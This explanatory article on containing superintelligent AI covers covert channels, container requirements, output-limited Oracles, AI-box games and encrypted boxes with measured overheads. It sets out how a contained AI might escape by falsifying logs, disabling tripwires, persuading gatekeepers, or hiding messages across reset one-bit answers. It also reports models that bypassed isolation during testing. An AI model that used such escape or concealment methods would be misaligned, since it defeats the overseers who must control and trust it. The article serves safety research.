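# Heavy containment of superintelligent AI: what it costs and why competing developers may not adopt it

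## What containment is and how its burden is graded

AI containment is the practice of preventing an AI system from affecting anything outside the environment its developers allow, while keeping what they observe of the system trustworthy. Most writing on it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Nobody had built either when the idea of containment took shape. The strictest proposals would allow a superintelligence only a few yes/no answers, run it only in encrypted form, or seal it in a remote site. All of these would make the system much slower or much less useful, so developers who compete with one another may not adopt them.

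Researchers usually use "boxing" and "confinement" to mean the same thing as "containment." However, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) limits "confinement" to measures built into the AI system, and uses "containment" to include measures in the rest of the world as well, such as enforcement.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem comes from ordinary computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data back to its owner. Besides the obvious leaks through files and messages, he described several less obvious ones. A program can encode data in the bill that its owner receives. It can open and close a shared file, and another program can read one bit at a time by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary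 its use of the processor or disk, and a second program on the same machine can decode the message from the changes in performance. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson used the term "covert channels" for paths that nobody designed to carry information. Writers on AI containment often call them "side channels." In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on AI confinement since about 2011, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code.

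Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would stop every leak on the list. Lampson dismissed this as quite impractical, since even reading input or sharing processor time involves such calls. He proposed instead trusting the operating system's supervisor to disguise what the program does, by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. He warned that this might be inefficient, and suggested a more efficient option for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit how much the covert channels can carry. Two years later, Steven Lipner wrote more bluntly that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University lecture slides, 2007). The trade-off between containment and usability has thus been recognized for about as long as the problem itself.

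*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applies Lampson's confinement problem to AI. It responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system was impossible, or at least pointless. Lampson was concerned that a program's owner would collect data the program leaked. With AI, the program itself is the suspect, and it may find ways out that its designers never considered, including persuading the staff to help it. Lampson also set aside the possibility that a program does not perform as advertised, because the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. A developer testing an AI can't rely on that evidence if the system can alter its own test results, because the wrong outputs would look right.

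The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), an AI safety research group, argues that it is not premature to study containment before a dangerous system exists. It points out that researchers successfully studied covert channels decades before anyone saw them in use.

### Why a test needs a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) addresses the danger of testing an AI system, which is less obvious than the danger of releasing one. Prudent teams test a system before using it, but testing a system at or above human level may itself be unsafe. Developers would have to run the first tests without knowing whether they were safe, because any test of whether the system is safe to test is also a test of the system.

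One example is an AI that plays Super Mario. The game is not dangerous, and neither is winning it. But the game, the operating system beneath it, the code that records the score and the researchers' monitoring tools are all programs that can have bugs. An AI that searches widely enough for ways to raise its score may learn to play better, or it may find an input that corrupts the scoring program. If it can run its own code through such a bug, it is no longer confined to the game, regardless of what the researchers see on their screen.

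A capable system might go further. MIRI's *The AGI Containment Problem*, the slides of a talk by Babcock, lists four things that AGIs with many different goals would tend to want: to score well on tests, control the machine they run on, gain outside resources, and make similar AGIs more likely to exist. Finding a security hole in the test environment could help with all four. This is a conjecture about systems that did not exist when Babcock gave the talk. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) accept that it may be false and treat it as an upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

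In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (TechRadar, *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*). The models were not superintelligent, and they were being tested on hacking, which is very different from playing Super Mario, but the harm still arose from a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training and testing the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (roughly, on the model's pursuing what its developers intend), so it restricts what the model can reach and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

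Babcock and colleagues agree with critics that containment is no long-term solution. They want to use it as a tool for developing and testing systems with stronger safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. Value learning means programming an AGI to learn and further what people value. Corrigibility means programming it to help its creators find and fix its bugs, or at least not to resist their efforts. An AGI with both properties would need no container, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to build one correctly the first time.

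### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container. The examples below come mostly from MIRI's slides.

- It has no unintended channels, in or out. This is Lampson's problem again, with newer cases. In 2015 Guri and colleagues showed that a program can access memory in a pattern that produces radio interference, which a reprogrammed mobile phone then picks up.
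- Its logs and debugging information are accurate. Developers judge the system by these records, so a system that can edit them can pass any test.
- Its tripwires are reliable. A tripwire is an automatic check that halts the system when it shows a specified sign of trouble, and it is worthless if the system can switch it off.
- Runs are reproducible. Given the same inputs, random seeds and software versions, the system behaves the same way again, and researchers can go back over a run that looked odd.
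- Reset is secure. Wiping a machine has to return it to a known state, which is harder than it sounds: attackers have hidden code in the controllers of hard disks and in the firmware of USB devices, from where it can reinfect a clean computer.
- Tests are isolated from each other, so that nothing the system does or learns in one carries over into the next.

The slides add a seventh rule, that the container runs only the code the developers want, in the places they want. Even reading the output can break this rule. Some terminal programs had flaws that let specially formed text run commands on a computer just by being displayed there.

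An air gap, the absence of any network connection, helps with the first requirement but does not fully meet it, since Guri's radio trick was aimed at air-gapped machines. It does very little for the other requirements. Babcock and colleagues point out that physical disconnection does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware that a system might modify to persist. An AI on a disconnected computer can still falsify its logs, and developers who trust those logs may then connect it themselves.

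Even an air gap, among the simplest measures in this literature, may also be too inconvenient to maintain. MIRI's slides predict that in practice researchers will run all AGI experiments on networked computers, because otherwise they could not get their work done. The slides suggest routers that restrict where messages can come from and go to as the likely compromise.

### Light, medium and heavy

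If convenience decides which containment measures developers adopt, it makes sense to sort the measures by how inconvenient they are. *The AGI Containment Problem* uses three grades. Light containment is about as cheap and convenient as using a software library. Medium containment adds a noticeable burden. Heavy containment severely reduces speed, ease of development or usefulness.

A year later, Babcock and the same two colleagues kept the names but redefined two of them, starting from the threat. If the system is superintelligent, developers must assume it can use any theoretically possible exploit, so the only acceptable container is one they have strong theoretical reason to believe cannot be circumvented. Heavy containment is containment that meets this standard. The researchers' examples are a few yes/no answers in shuffled order, a computation that stays encrypted throughout, and a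 data centre in a very inaccessible place.

In the 2017 guidelines, medium containment means measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. Their containment overhead, the factor by which they multiply the time or computing a piece of work needs, therefore stays below about ten. A one-month job could take most of a year under medium containment, though the guidelines also describe its costs as "modest" and MIRI's slides describe them as "large but reasonable". The definition of light containment hardly changes. It covers measures simple enough for researchers who do not expect their systems to reach human level at all, such as firewalls and standard software sandboxes.

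The 2016 grades rank containment only by its burden, while the 2017 grades define heavy containment by its guarantee and medium containment by its burden. The two schemes agree on many containment measures but differ in at least four places.

A container with a convincing proof of security and almost no overhead would be light if graded by cost but heavy if graded by guarantee. An inaccessible data centre is expensive, but distance does not stop a system from falsifying its logs or persuading the staff on site, and it is hard to see a strong theoretical reason to think the system could not escape. Babcock and colleagues still list it as heavy, apparently because of its cost.

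The third case is instruction-level virtualization, in which software stands between the program and the processor at every instruction. The guidelines list it as medium, but they also describe instruction-level emulation, a close relative if not the same thing, as imposing "heavy computational overhead". If that overhead exceeds a factor of ten, the measure has too much overhead for the medium grade and lacks the guarantee required for the heavy one. The 2017 scheme then has no grade for it, whereas the 2016 scale grades it heavy. The fourth case is a reliable mechanism that runs fast but does not work with the tools researchers like to use. The guidelines call this medium until someone fixes the incompatibility, though if "reliable" means secure against a superintelligence, it should be heavy by their own definition.

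If "heavy containment" means costly containment, then "heavy containment is costly" is true by definition and uninformative. If it means containment with a guarantee, the same sentence is an engineering claim that a good enough invention could overturn. The most useful definition combines the two, as containment meant to hold even a superintelligence at a severe cost. Babcock and colleagues implicitly use this sense when they describe existing research as concentrating on measures with high reliability and very high cost.

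Some researchers doubt that anything can meet the 2017 standard. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Yampolskiy had also become more pessimistic by then. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he calls powerful AI systems uncontainable, though he notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. The 2021 proof rules out less than its title suggests, because Lampson's total isolation can hold any program without predicting what it would do if it were free. The proof also assumes that one can simulate the program without affecting the outside world, which already requires a working container. It does imply, however, that no general method can certify that whatever comes out of the box is harmless to act on.

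### The argument from competition

With the grades in place, the case that *The AGI Containment Problem* makes against relying on heavy containment comes down to three premises.

1. The schemes strong enough for a superintelligence are very costly.
2. Teams that compete with one another will not bear such costs.
3. Cheaper measures still reduce risk.

Light and medium containment therefore deserve serious work, even from people who think only heavy containment could hold a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues call the earlier focus on heavy measures sensible, since people easily misjudge risks and a container that works matters more than one that runs fast, but they don't think research should stop there. The engineering was slow to follow. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for software that isolates malicious AI models, claimed to be the first account of AI confinement in fine-grained systems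 detail.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that heavy measures would cause anyone applying them to fall behind, but the 2017 guidelines support this premise least. They cite a theoretical model of a race between AI developers, but no case of a team that considered such a measure and rejected it. The premise also does not apply to a project with no close rival, or to one whose rivals have to bear the same burden.

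The third premise is modest, since Babcock and colleagues think light containment is unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence. They expect it to help with weaker systems, and to help teams that don't yet have an AGI and only need to keep one from escaping before they notice what they have built. The value of light containment therefore depends on how much of the total danger comes from systems it can hold. Someone who thinks nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence can accept the premise and still think light containment would reduce that danger very little.

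The cost varies considerably between heavy containment schemes, and the guidelines give no figure for any of the three they list.

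## Limiting what the system can say

Limiting output is the heavy measure whose drawbacks are easiest to work out, because output can be counted in bits. If a system can affect the world only through what people read from it, it can do less harm and less good when they read less.

### Chalmers's simulated world

David Chalmers, whose doubts prompted Yampolskiy's work on confinement, wanted developers to create AI inside a simulation. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk, lists four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills," allow no external input, and go slow. A red pill, a term from *The Matrix*, is anything a simulated being can do to get out. The AI could act freely in the simulation while people watched from outside and judged whether it was benign.

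The ban on input matters as much as the ban on red pills. A superintelligence that had read human books could learn a lot about human psychology. Without ever speaking to the people watching its simulation, it could then behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted developers to keep information about people out of the simulation, along with any hint that somebody had designed it, though he accepted that some hints would remain.

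By 2010, Chalmers had concluded that the ideal of letting no information out was unattainable. An AI that nobody observes is no use to anyone, and observing it already lets information out. The developers will also have some way to give the system more access, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. A superintelligence that can communicate with them could offer to cure diseases or end poverty if they let it out. Chalmers thought that if it wanted to escape, it almost certainly would. He still recommended keeping early systems in simulated worlds, because people could probably observe these systems for a while without giving them any control.

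Besides being leaky, the simulation would need enormous processing power to model anything like a whole physical world, and the AI could run no faster than its host computer allows. A less demanding design simulates a simple world and runs the AI's thinking in a separate program, but then the AI can't examine or improve itself from inside the simulation without special access. Chalmers did not mind if this slowed things down, since people would have more time to study early systems. But he remarked that competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints.

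The ban on input also makes the system less useful. A system with no information about people could still do mathematics, but it could not help with a medical problem until someone told it about human bodies. Chalmers proposed relaxing the restrictions in stages for systems that seemed benign, first allowing limited communication and later giving them physical devices and access to their own code.

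### The AI-box games

Some of the evidence that a system could persuade people to release it comes from a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI in a box, and other people played gatekeepers who could let him out. According to Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Yudkowsky got out in three of five games using only argument. The first gatekeeper had $10 at stake. People offered thousands of dollars for the last three games, and Yudkowsky won one of those and lost two, as he wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). Armstrong expects a real system to do much better because it might be equivalent to a committee of very persuasive people who think extremely fast and cooperate perfectly.

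The game is a very weak experiment. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can tell which arguments worked, or whether they would work on other people. Other people have played since, but their games share most of these problems. All the players were human, and every gatekeeper knew that nothing dangerous would get out. A superintelligence should be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a real gatekeeper should be harder to persuade than a volunteer, and the games cannot show which difference matters more.

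They do show that some people who had agreed to keep the box shut opened it after a conversation. That is a good reason not to rely on a gatekeeper's willpower, though it is little evidence of how often gatekeepers would fail. A better test would need a superintelligent system. In HotAir's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy calls this a Catch-22 because researchers can't fully test their security measures until superintelligence exists, but they need working measures to develop it safely.

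### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed a protocol that does away with conversation. Open-ended questions, he argued, give an AI room for social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what it wants. He would instead allow only "safe questions," which a person could answer without the AI, given enough time. An exchange would go roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes a question with a short list of possible answers, ideally two.
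2. A group of experts reviews it to make sure that it is safe.
3. A simple program passes the question to the AI. The program has no intelligence of its own and no means of releasing the AI.
4. The AI chooses an answer. If there were two options, one bit comes out.

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. One works, but she doesn't know which. If she tries the wrong one first, the cure arrives three years late, so a correct answer from the AI saves a year and a half on average. Yampolskiy considered the question safe because the two answers are equally likely, people could find the answer themselves, and it is hard to hide a message in a one-bit answer.

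He believed the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked. But in IAI, he describes secure long-term confinement as unlikely and hopes the protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

It may be hard to hide a message in one bit, but an AI that answers many questions could spell one out in the sequence of yeses and noes, much as Lampson's program could by locking and unlocking a file. The 2017 containment guidelines include shuffling the answers before release in their example of heavy containment. If the AI can't predict the order in which people will see its answers, shuffling scrambles any message that depends on that order. Someone who sees only the shuffled answers can then learn only the number of yeses. With twenty answers there are 21 possible totals, which carry a little over four bits instead of twenty.

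However, people have to know which answer belongs to which question, so the AI could use the questions to put its answers in order. If it had seen the whole batch, it could spread a message across its answers in the alphabetical order of the questions, and anyone who guessed the scheme could read it. To prevent this, developers would also have to keep the AI from knowing the other questions.

People may also not stick to the protocol for long. Once a few answers had proved valuable, someone would want to allow a fourth option or a sentence of explanation. Each change would look small, and a team with a rival close behind would have a reason to make it. The AI might encourage this simply by being right. A proof that one-bit answers are safe would not apply to these longer answers.

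### The Oracle and its precautions

An Oracle is an AI that is allowed only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Armstrong summarizes their precautions in his paper. The precautions start with a physically isolated machine that has no manipulators and communicates only by text. They also include further safeguards, because an Oracle might still use text to persuade someone to let it out.

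The simplest restriction is to allow only the answers "yes," "no" and "undetermined," which carry about 1.6 bits each. Letting the Oracle give a probability to three significant figures raises this to about ten bits. Armstrong notes that this increases the risk, although people might then need fewer follow-up questions.

The next measure is resetting the Oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. Developers could also run it in nested virtual machines, so that it might mistake another layer of simulation for the real world. Armstrong ranks limits on input below both measures. A superintelligence could infer a huge amount from any question, and people have no way to calculate how much they have revealed.

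He has more hope for spot checks. People would ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves, then thoroughly check perhaps a thousand of the Oracle's answers, picked at random. They would have to pick after the Oracle had answered, because an Oracle that could identify the test questions could answer only those honestly. If all thousand answers were correct, the Oracle's overall error rate would very likely be below about 0.3%. That would be good evidence that the Oracle doesn't lie often, but the check would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a single false answer in a million, given at the moment when it matters most. The checks are also slow and expensive, and one takes three years in the cancer example.

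Developers can also put the same question to several different Oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. This works best for questions with many possible wrong answers. A yes/no question has only one, so two Oracles that both lie will agree without coordinating. Developers who restrict Oracles to a few possible answers therefore weaken this check.

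Armstrong calls his review of the control methods "a generally discouraging exercise." Even a well-boxed Oracle could use its answers to steer human development in a direction of its choosing, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. He nevertheless argues that a safe Oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. People with opposed values would disagree about what such an AI should do, but they could all agree that an Oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. This makes the goal simpler to state, but perhaps not simple enough, since Armstrong also points out that "staying in the box" is hard to define. For example, the definition would have to allow waste heat to leave the box but not a laser beam.

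Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the motive for manipulation. An Oracle that developers always switch off before anyone sees its answer has nothing to gain by manipulating people, but it is also "totally useless." Their counterfactual Oracle receives a meaningful score only when nobody sees its answer. It never knows when that will be, so it should answer every question as if nobody will read the answer. *Contest*, a 2019 competition announcement, describes this as one of the two safest designs, along with a low-bandwidth Oracle that must choose from a short list. The counterfactual design can allow longer answers, but only if a machine can score them without a person reading them. It also relies on the system pursuing the objective its developers gave it, an assumption containment is supposed to avoid. The competition offered $1,000 for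 good questions to ask such Oracles, which suggests that their uses weren't obvious.

### What twenty answers can carry

Suppose developers allow twenty yes/no answers per session. Those carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 possible messages. A small program of 10,000 bytes contains 80,000 bits, which an ordinary computer transmits in a fraction of a second. The AI would need 4,000 sessions to deliver it, or about eleven years at one session a day. If the experts spent an hour reviewing each question, the reviews alone would take one full-time panel about forty years.

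The system therefore cannot feasibly write software, design machines, draft reports or explain a proof. Acting as an agent is even less feasible, because an agent has to take many steps and adjust to the result of each one. The containment overhead for this kind of work is far above a factor of ten, the upper limit of medium containment.

A system limited to yes-or-no answers would still have some uses. A mathematician could ask whether a conjecture is true before spending years trying to prove it. She would then know whether to try to prove or disprove it, though she would still have to find the proof herself. A chemist with a list of a million compounds could find out which one to test first in twenty answers, by asking each time whether it is in the first half of the remaining list.

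A few bits can save a lot of time when the alternative is slow. If Yampolskiy's scientist had sixteen possible cures instead of two, and could test only one at a time, she would need 25.5 years on average to find the one that works. Four correct one-bit answers would reduce that to three years. But people must already have thought of all sixteen cures. An Oracle under these limits can choose between human ideas, but it has almost no room to contribute its own.

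How much usefulness developers lose by this limit depends on what they want the system to do. A twenty-bit Oracle might be extremely valuable to a research institute with many hard either/or questions, but a company that sells software, or access to an AI that writes it, would have no product to sell.

The twenty-bit limit also hampers testing, which Babcock and colleagues gave as their reason for building containers. Developers who want to understand a system read its logs, which contain millions of bits that the system has influenced. If they apply the limit to everything people see, they can barely debug the system. If they exempt the logs, a superintelligence can write its message there, which is the problem Chalmers raised about observation.

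### When one bit misleads

The low limit also restricts what a hostile system could smuggle out. An escape program of 10,000 bytes would need 4,000 sessions, the same as a useful program of that size, but a plea of 100 characters, at eight bits each, would need only 40.

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considers Toby Ord's proposal for an AI that can only answer yes/no questions and is reset after every answer. The reset should stop the AI from spreading a message over several answers. But every run starts from the same program, so each could independently work out the same plan and infer from the question which part of the message to send. Häggström concludes that the AI may in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message. It is unclear whether this would work in practice, which depends on whether the AI can hide that it is answering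 dishonestly.

The dishonesty could be hard to hide. If the message has nothing to do with the questions, the bit the AI needs to send will match the true answer only about half the time, so about half of its answers will be false. Checking ten random answers would then miss the deception only about once in a thousand times. The AI could reduce its false answers to one in two hundred by using just one answer in a hundred for its message, but sending the 10,000-byte program would then take eight million answers. With a more efficient code, the AI could send the message with fewer lies. It could also lie undetected on questions that nobody can check.

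An AI could also do harm without any hidden message, by giving bad advice. If one of two possible cures has a terrible side effect that nobody has foreseen, a scientist choosing at random picks it half the time, whereas a hostile AI that knows about it picks it every time. Yampolskiy therefore seems too optimistic. He thought that the answer to a safe question could speed up progress but not change the outcome, since people would have found the answer anyway.

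Suppose people decided *n* yes/no questions by tossing a coin, and the chance that this led to disaster was *p*. If an AI chose the answers instead, it could raise that chance to at most 2ⁿ × *p*, because coin tosses would produce even the worst set of answers with probability 1/2ⁿ. One answer can therefore at most double the risk. Twenty answers can multiply it by about a million, which would turn a one-in-a-trillion risk into one in a million, but might turn a one-in-a-million risk into a near certainty. This assumes that nothing except the answers gets out, and that people are as careful as they would be after tossing a coin. They might well be less careful if they believed that a superintelligence had given them the answers.

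A better defense is to ask only questions whose answers people can check independently, and to check each answer before relying on it. Factoring a large number is close to ideal. If someone multiplies two primes to make a 2,048-bit number, finding the primes again is extremely hard for people, but an AI could spell out a 1,024-bit factor in 52 sessions, and any laptop could confirm it by division. Although the answer is long, only the two primes would pass the check, so the AI has almost no freedom to hide anything in it. If the AI is instead asked for a program that sorts a list, countless programs would pass the test, and it could choose among them for its own reasons. Safety depends more on how many different answers would pass the check than on how long the answer is.

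This largely meets the objection for mathematics, and for searches whose results can be tested conclusively. It works less well for medicine. A trial can show within three years whether a drug shrinks tumors, but not whether it causes another disease after thirty. It works worst for advice about policy or strategy, because people can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

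## Running the system in encrypted form

Limits on output apply only to what people read, so an AI restricted to one-bit answers might still send a message through a side channel. One heavy containment measure closes the side channels by running the AI only in encrypted form, on a machine that does not have the key.

### Computing on encrypted data

With ordinary encryption, anyone who wants to work on a file has to decrypt it first. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer carry out any calculation on encrypted data without the secret key, and the result is encrypted too. Cryptographers suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody knew whether it was possible until Craig Gentry constructed a scheme in 2009.

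One of the simplest schemes uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. The key holder encrypts a bit by choosing a small number, odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0, and adding a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 5 + 7 × 101 = 712, and a 0 might become 6 + 4 × 101 = 410. To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

Anyone can now calculate with these numbers without knowing the key. Their sum is 1,122, which leaves an odd remainder, 11, and so decrypts to 1, the right answer for 1 + 0. Their product is 291,920, which leaves an even remainder, 30, and so decrypts to 0, the right answer for 1 × 0. Any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of bits, so in principle this method can run any program.

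The small numbers, which cryptographers call noise, grow at every step. If someone multiplies 291,920 by 712 again, the noise becomes 30 × 5 = 150, which is larger than the key. Dividing the product by the key then leaves a remainder of 49, so the result decrypts to 1 when it should be 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but their noise also eventually grows too large for correct decryption.

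Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. The computer receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces the same data, still encrypted but with less noise, so the calculation can continue as long as the computer keeps bootstrapping.

### Christiano's box

In 2010, Paul Christiano, a cryptographer who later worked on AI safety, recommended homomorphic encryption as a way to contain arbitrarily dangerous AIs, as *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* recounts. He imagined that someone had designed a self-improving AI with unknown or hostile goals. The developers want it to design a friendly AI for them, meaning one whose good behavior a program can verify. They would proceed like this:

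1. They generate a public key and a secret key, and encrypt the AI along with any information they want it to have.
2. A computer that has only the public key runs the encrypted AI.
3. The AI writes its proposal, the code of a new AI, to an output channel that is also encrypted.
4. After some time, the developers destroy the original AI.
5. The computer tests the proposal under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit, pass or fail.
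6. The developers decrypt that bit and nothing else.
7. If the proposal failed, they stop. If it passed, the computer runs the new AI under encryption, and they decrypt only what the new AI outputs.

The box would also work for more modest requests. Christiano suggested problems with one correct answer that a program can check, such as factoring. If people checked the factors themselves, they would see wrong answers too, and a wrong answer could contain a message. With the box, nobody sees the wrong answers, though the AI can still refuse to help.

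FHE makes it infeasible for anyone without the secret key to tell the encryptions of two different programs apart. Everything the computer does, including its heat, radio emissions and timing, follows from the encrypted data and the public key. If the AI could use any of these to have a detectable effect on the world, an observer could distinguish its run from that of a harmless program of the same size, which would break the encryption. Unlike a list of precautions, this argument covers side channels that nobody has thought of yet. Of the three examples of heavy containment in the 2017 guidelines, this one comes closest to providing the strong theoretical reason they require.

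### What the guarantee depends on

The scheme needs an automatic test that a superintelligence can't fool. Such a test is trivial to write for factoring, but nobody knows how to write one for friendliness. Christiano accepted that doing so was probably incredibly difficult, but thought it might still be much easier than building a friendly AI directly.

The 2021 proof shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people. It does not rule out a safety test that rejects any program it cannot verify. Developers could require the AI to supply a proof of safety along with its design, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But they would first have to define "safe" mathematically, and the AI could look for a gap in their definition. If it found one, the box would certify a dangerous system as safe and release it.

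The AI also must not be able to reach the secret key. A machine must eventually use that key to decrypt the pass-or-fail bit, and Christiano warned that this machine might leak the key through its radiation. Encryption protects the computer running the AI from such leaks, but not the computer that holds the key. A similar leak occurred with the 131-B2, a Bell Telephone cipher machine that the US military used during the Second World War and whose encryption was unbreakable in theory. In 1943, a Bell researcher noticed that every step of the machine produced a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and that the original message could be worked out from the spikes.

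Dividing the key among several people would help protect it from theft. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes running an AGI under FHE and splitting the key so that a minimum number of custodians must cooperate to send it anything readable or to read its output. If the AGI misbehaved, the custodians would destroy enough pieces to make the key unrecoverable. The paper acknowledges that someone might steal enough pieces to reassemble the key, and that nobody knows how intelligent a system would have to be to break the encryption. The custodians would also read the AGI's output regularly, which brings back the danger that it will persuade them.

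FHE is secure only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, which is unproven. The main evidence is that nobody has found an efficient way to solve them, but a superintelligence might. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes two results that Anthropic published in July 2026, both produced by its model Claude Mythos. One was an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other improved an existing kind of attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither was an attack on FHE, but they show that AI can already find weaknesses that human cryptographers had missed. It therefore seems unwise to assume that a much stronger system couldn't solve these problems just because humans haven't.

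Bootstrapping adds a smaller worry of the same kind, because it usually leaves an encrypted copy of the secret key on the machine that runs the AI. Cryptographers know of no attack that uses this copy to break the standard schemes, but it is typically hard to prove that none exists.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the box is a poor place to test an AI. Developers can't read encrypted logs, and decrypting them would defeat the purpose of containment, as would exempting logs from an output limit. Developers would have to decide in advance what they wanted to know and write an automatic test for it. Each run would return only "pass" or "fail", which would make debugging difficult.

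### The measured overhead

FHE is slow because every simple operation on ordinary data becomes a large calculation on encrypted data. Kun (2024) estimates that current software takes about a millisecond to compute one logic gate under encryption, while an older processor completes a whole instruction in about a nanosecond. A naively translated program therefore runs at least a million times slower.

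A critic of Christiano's box estimates the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The critic thinks it could fall to 10 to 100 times with breakthroughs in both algorithms and specialized chips, but argues that even this would be too much for a company with competitors. The optimistic figure is hard to reconcile with the critic's own view that encryption inherently multiplies the amount of data and the number of operations by 100 to 1,000. To reach it, the new chips would have to handle encrypted numbers considerably more efficiently than today's chips handle ordinary ones.

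Measurements are more useful than either estimate. Three research groups reported timings in 2026 for Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model with eight billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called THEMIS, which took 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a prompt of the same length.

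Writing an answer takes longer, because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. That figure is an estimate of a full run, made by timing the model's components separately and adding up the times.

For comparison, an ordinary run has to read all the model's weights from memory at least once. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. At the memory speeds that You and colleagues list, one read takes 4.8 milliseconds on an H100 and 7.8 on an A100.

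| System | Task | Chip | Encrypted | Ordinary, at minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEMIS (Fan and colleagues) | Process 128 tokens | H100 | 366.4 s | 4.8 ms | about 77,000 |
| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Process 128 tokens | H100 | 94.5 s | 4.8 ms | about 20,000 |
| Cachemir (Yu and colleagues) | Generate one token | A100 | 96.6 s | 7.8 ms | about 12,000 |

Ordinary software takes longer than these minimums. If it takes three times as long, the ratios fall to between about 4,000 and 26,000. On the other hand, an ordinary chip can generate tokens for many conversations in a single pass over the weights, which widens the gap in cost per token for a busy service. Either way, the overhead is well within the critic's range and hundreds or thousands of times above the limit for medium containment. At Cachemir's speed, an answer of 448 tokens, less than a page of text, would take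 twelve hours, compared with an ordinary minimum of three and a half seconds.

These systems slow computation far less than Kun's millionfold estimate, partly because they run on graphics chips and pack many numbers into each ciphertext. One Cachemir ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, and a single encrypted operation acts on all of them. Without packing, the slowdown is much larger. The critic mentions that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, which would be billions of times slower than normal and far outside the critic's own range.

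The speedups do not seem to have reduced accuracy much, though the evidence is thin. You et al. found a very small error in the model's decrypted internal state. Fan et al. had not yet reported the encrypted model's score on a standard test of text prediction, but the model gave the expected next token in all three repetitions of one example.

The overhead is also falling quickly. You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with a reported 602 seconds for an earlier system. But TurboFHE's ratio of 20,000 would still have to fall 2,000-fold to reach ten.

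Neural networks are also unusually well suited to FHE, since they do much the same arithmetic on every input. Many other programs save time by skipping work they don't need. As Kun points out, an encrypted program can't do this, because finishing early would reveal something about the data. It always has to run for as long as the worst case requires. An ordinary program can find a name in a sorted list of a million by looking at about twenty entries, while an encrypted one has to go through the whole list. Some modern language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since they use only some of their weights for each token. Under encryption they would have to use all of them or reveal which ones were used. Fixed running time helps containment by closing the timing channel, but it increases the computation required.

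### From private questions to a hidden AI

All three systems are designed to protect users' privacy by keeping their questions secret from the company that runs the model. The model sits unencrypted on the company's server. Christiano's box must also hide the AI, because his guarantee depends on nobody being able to tell which program is running.

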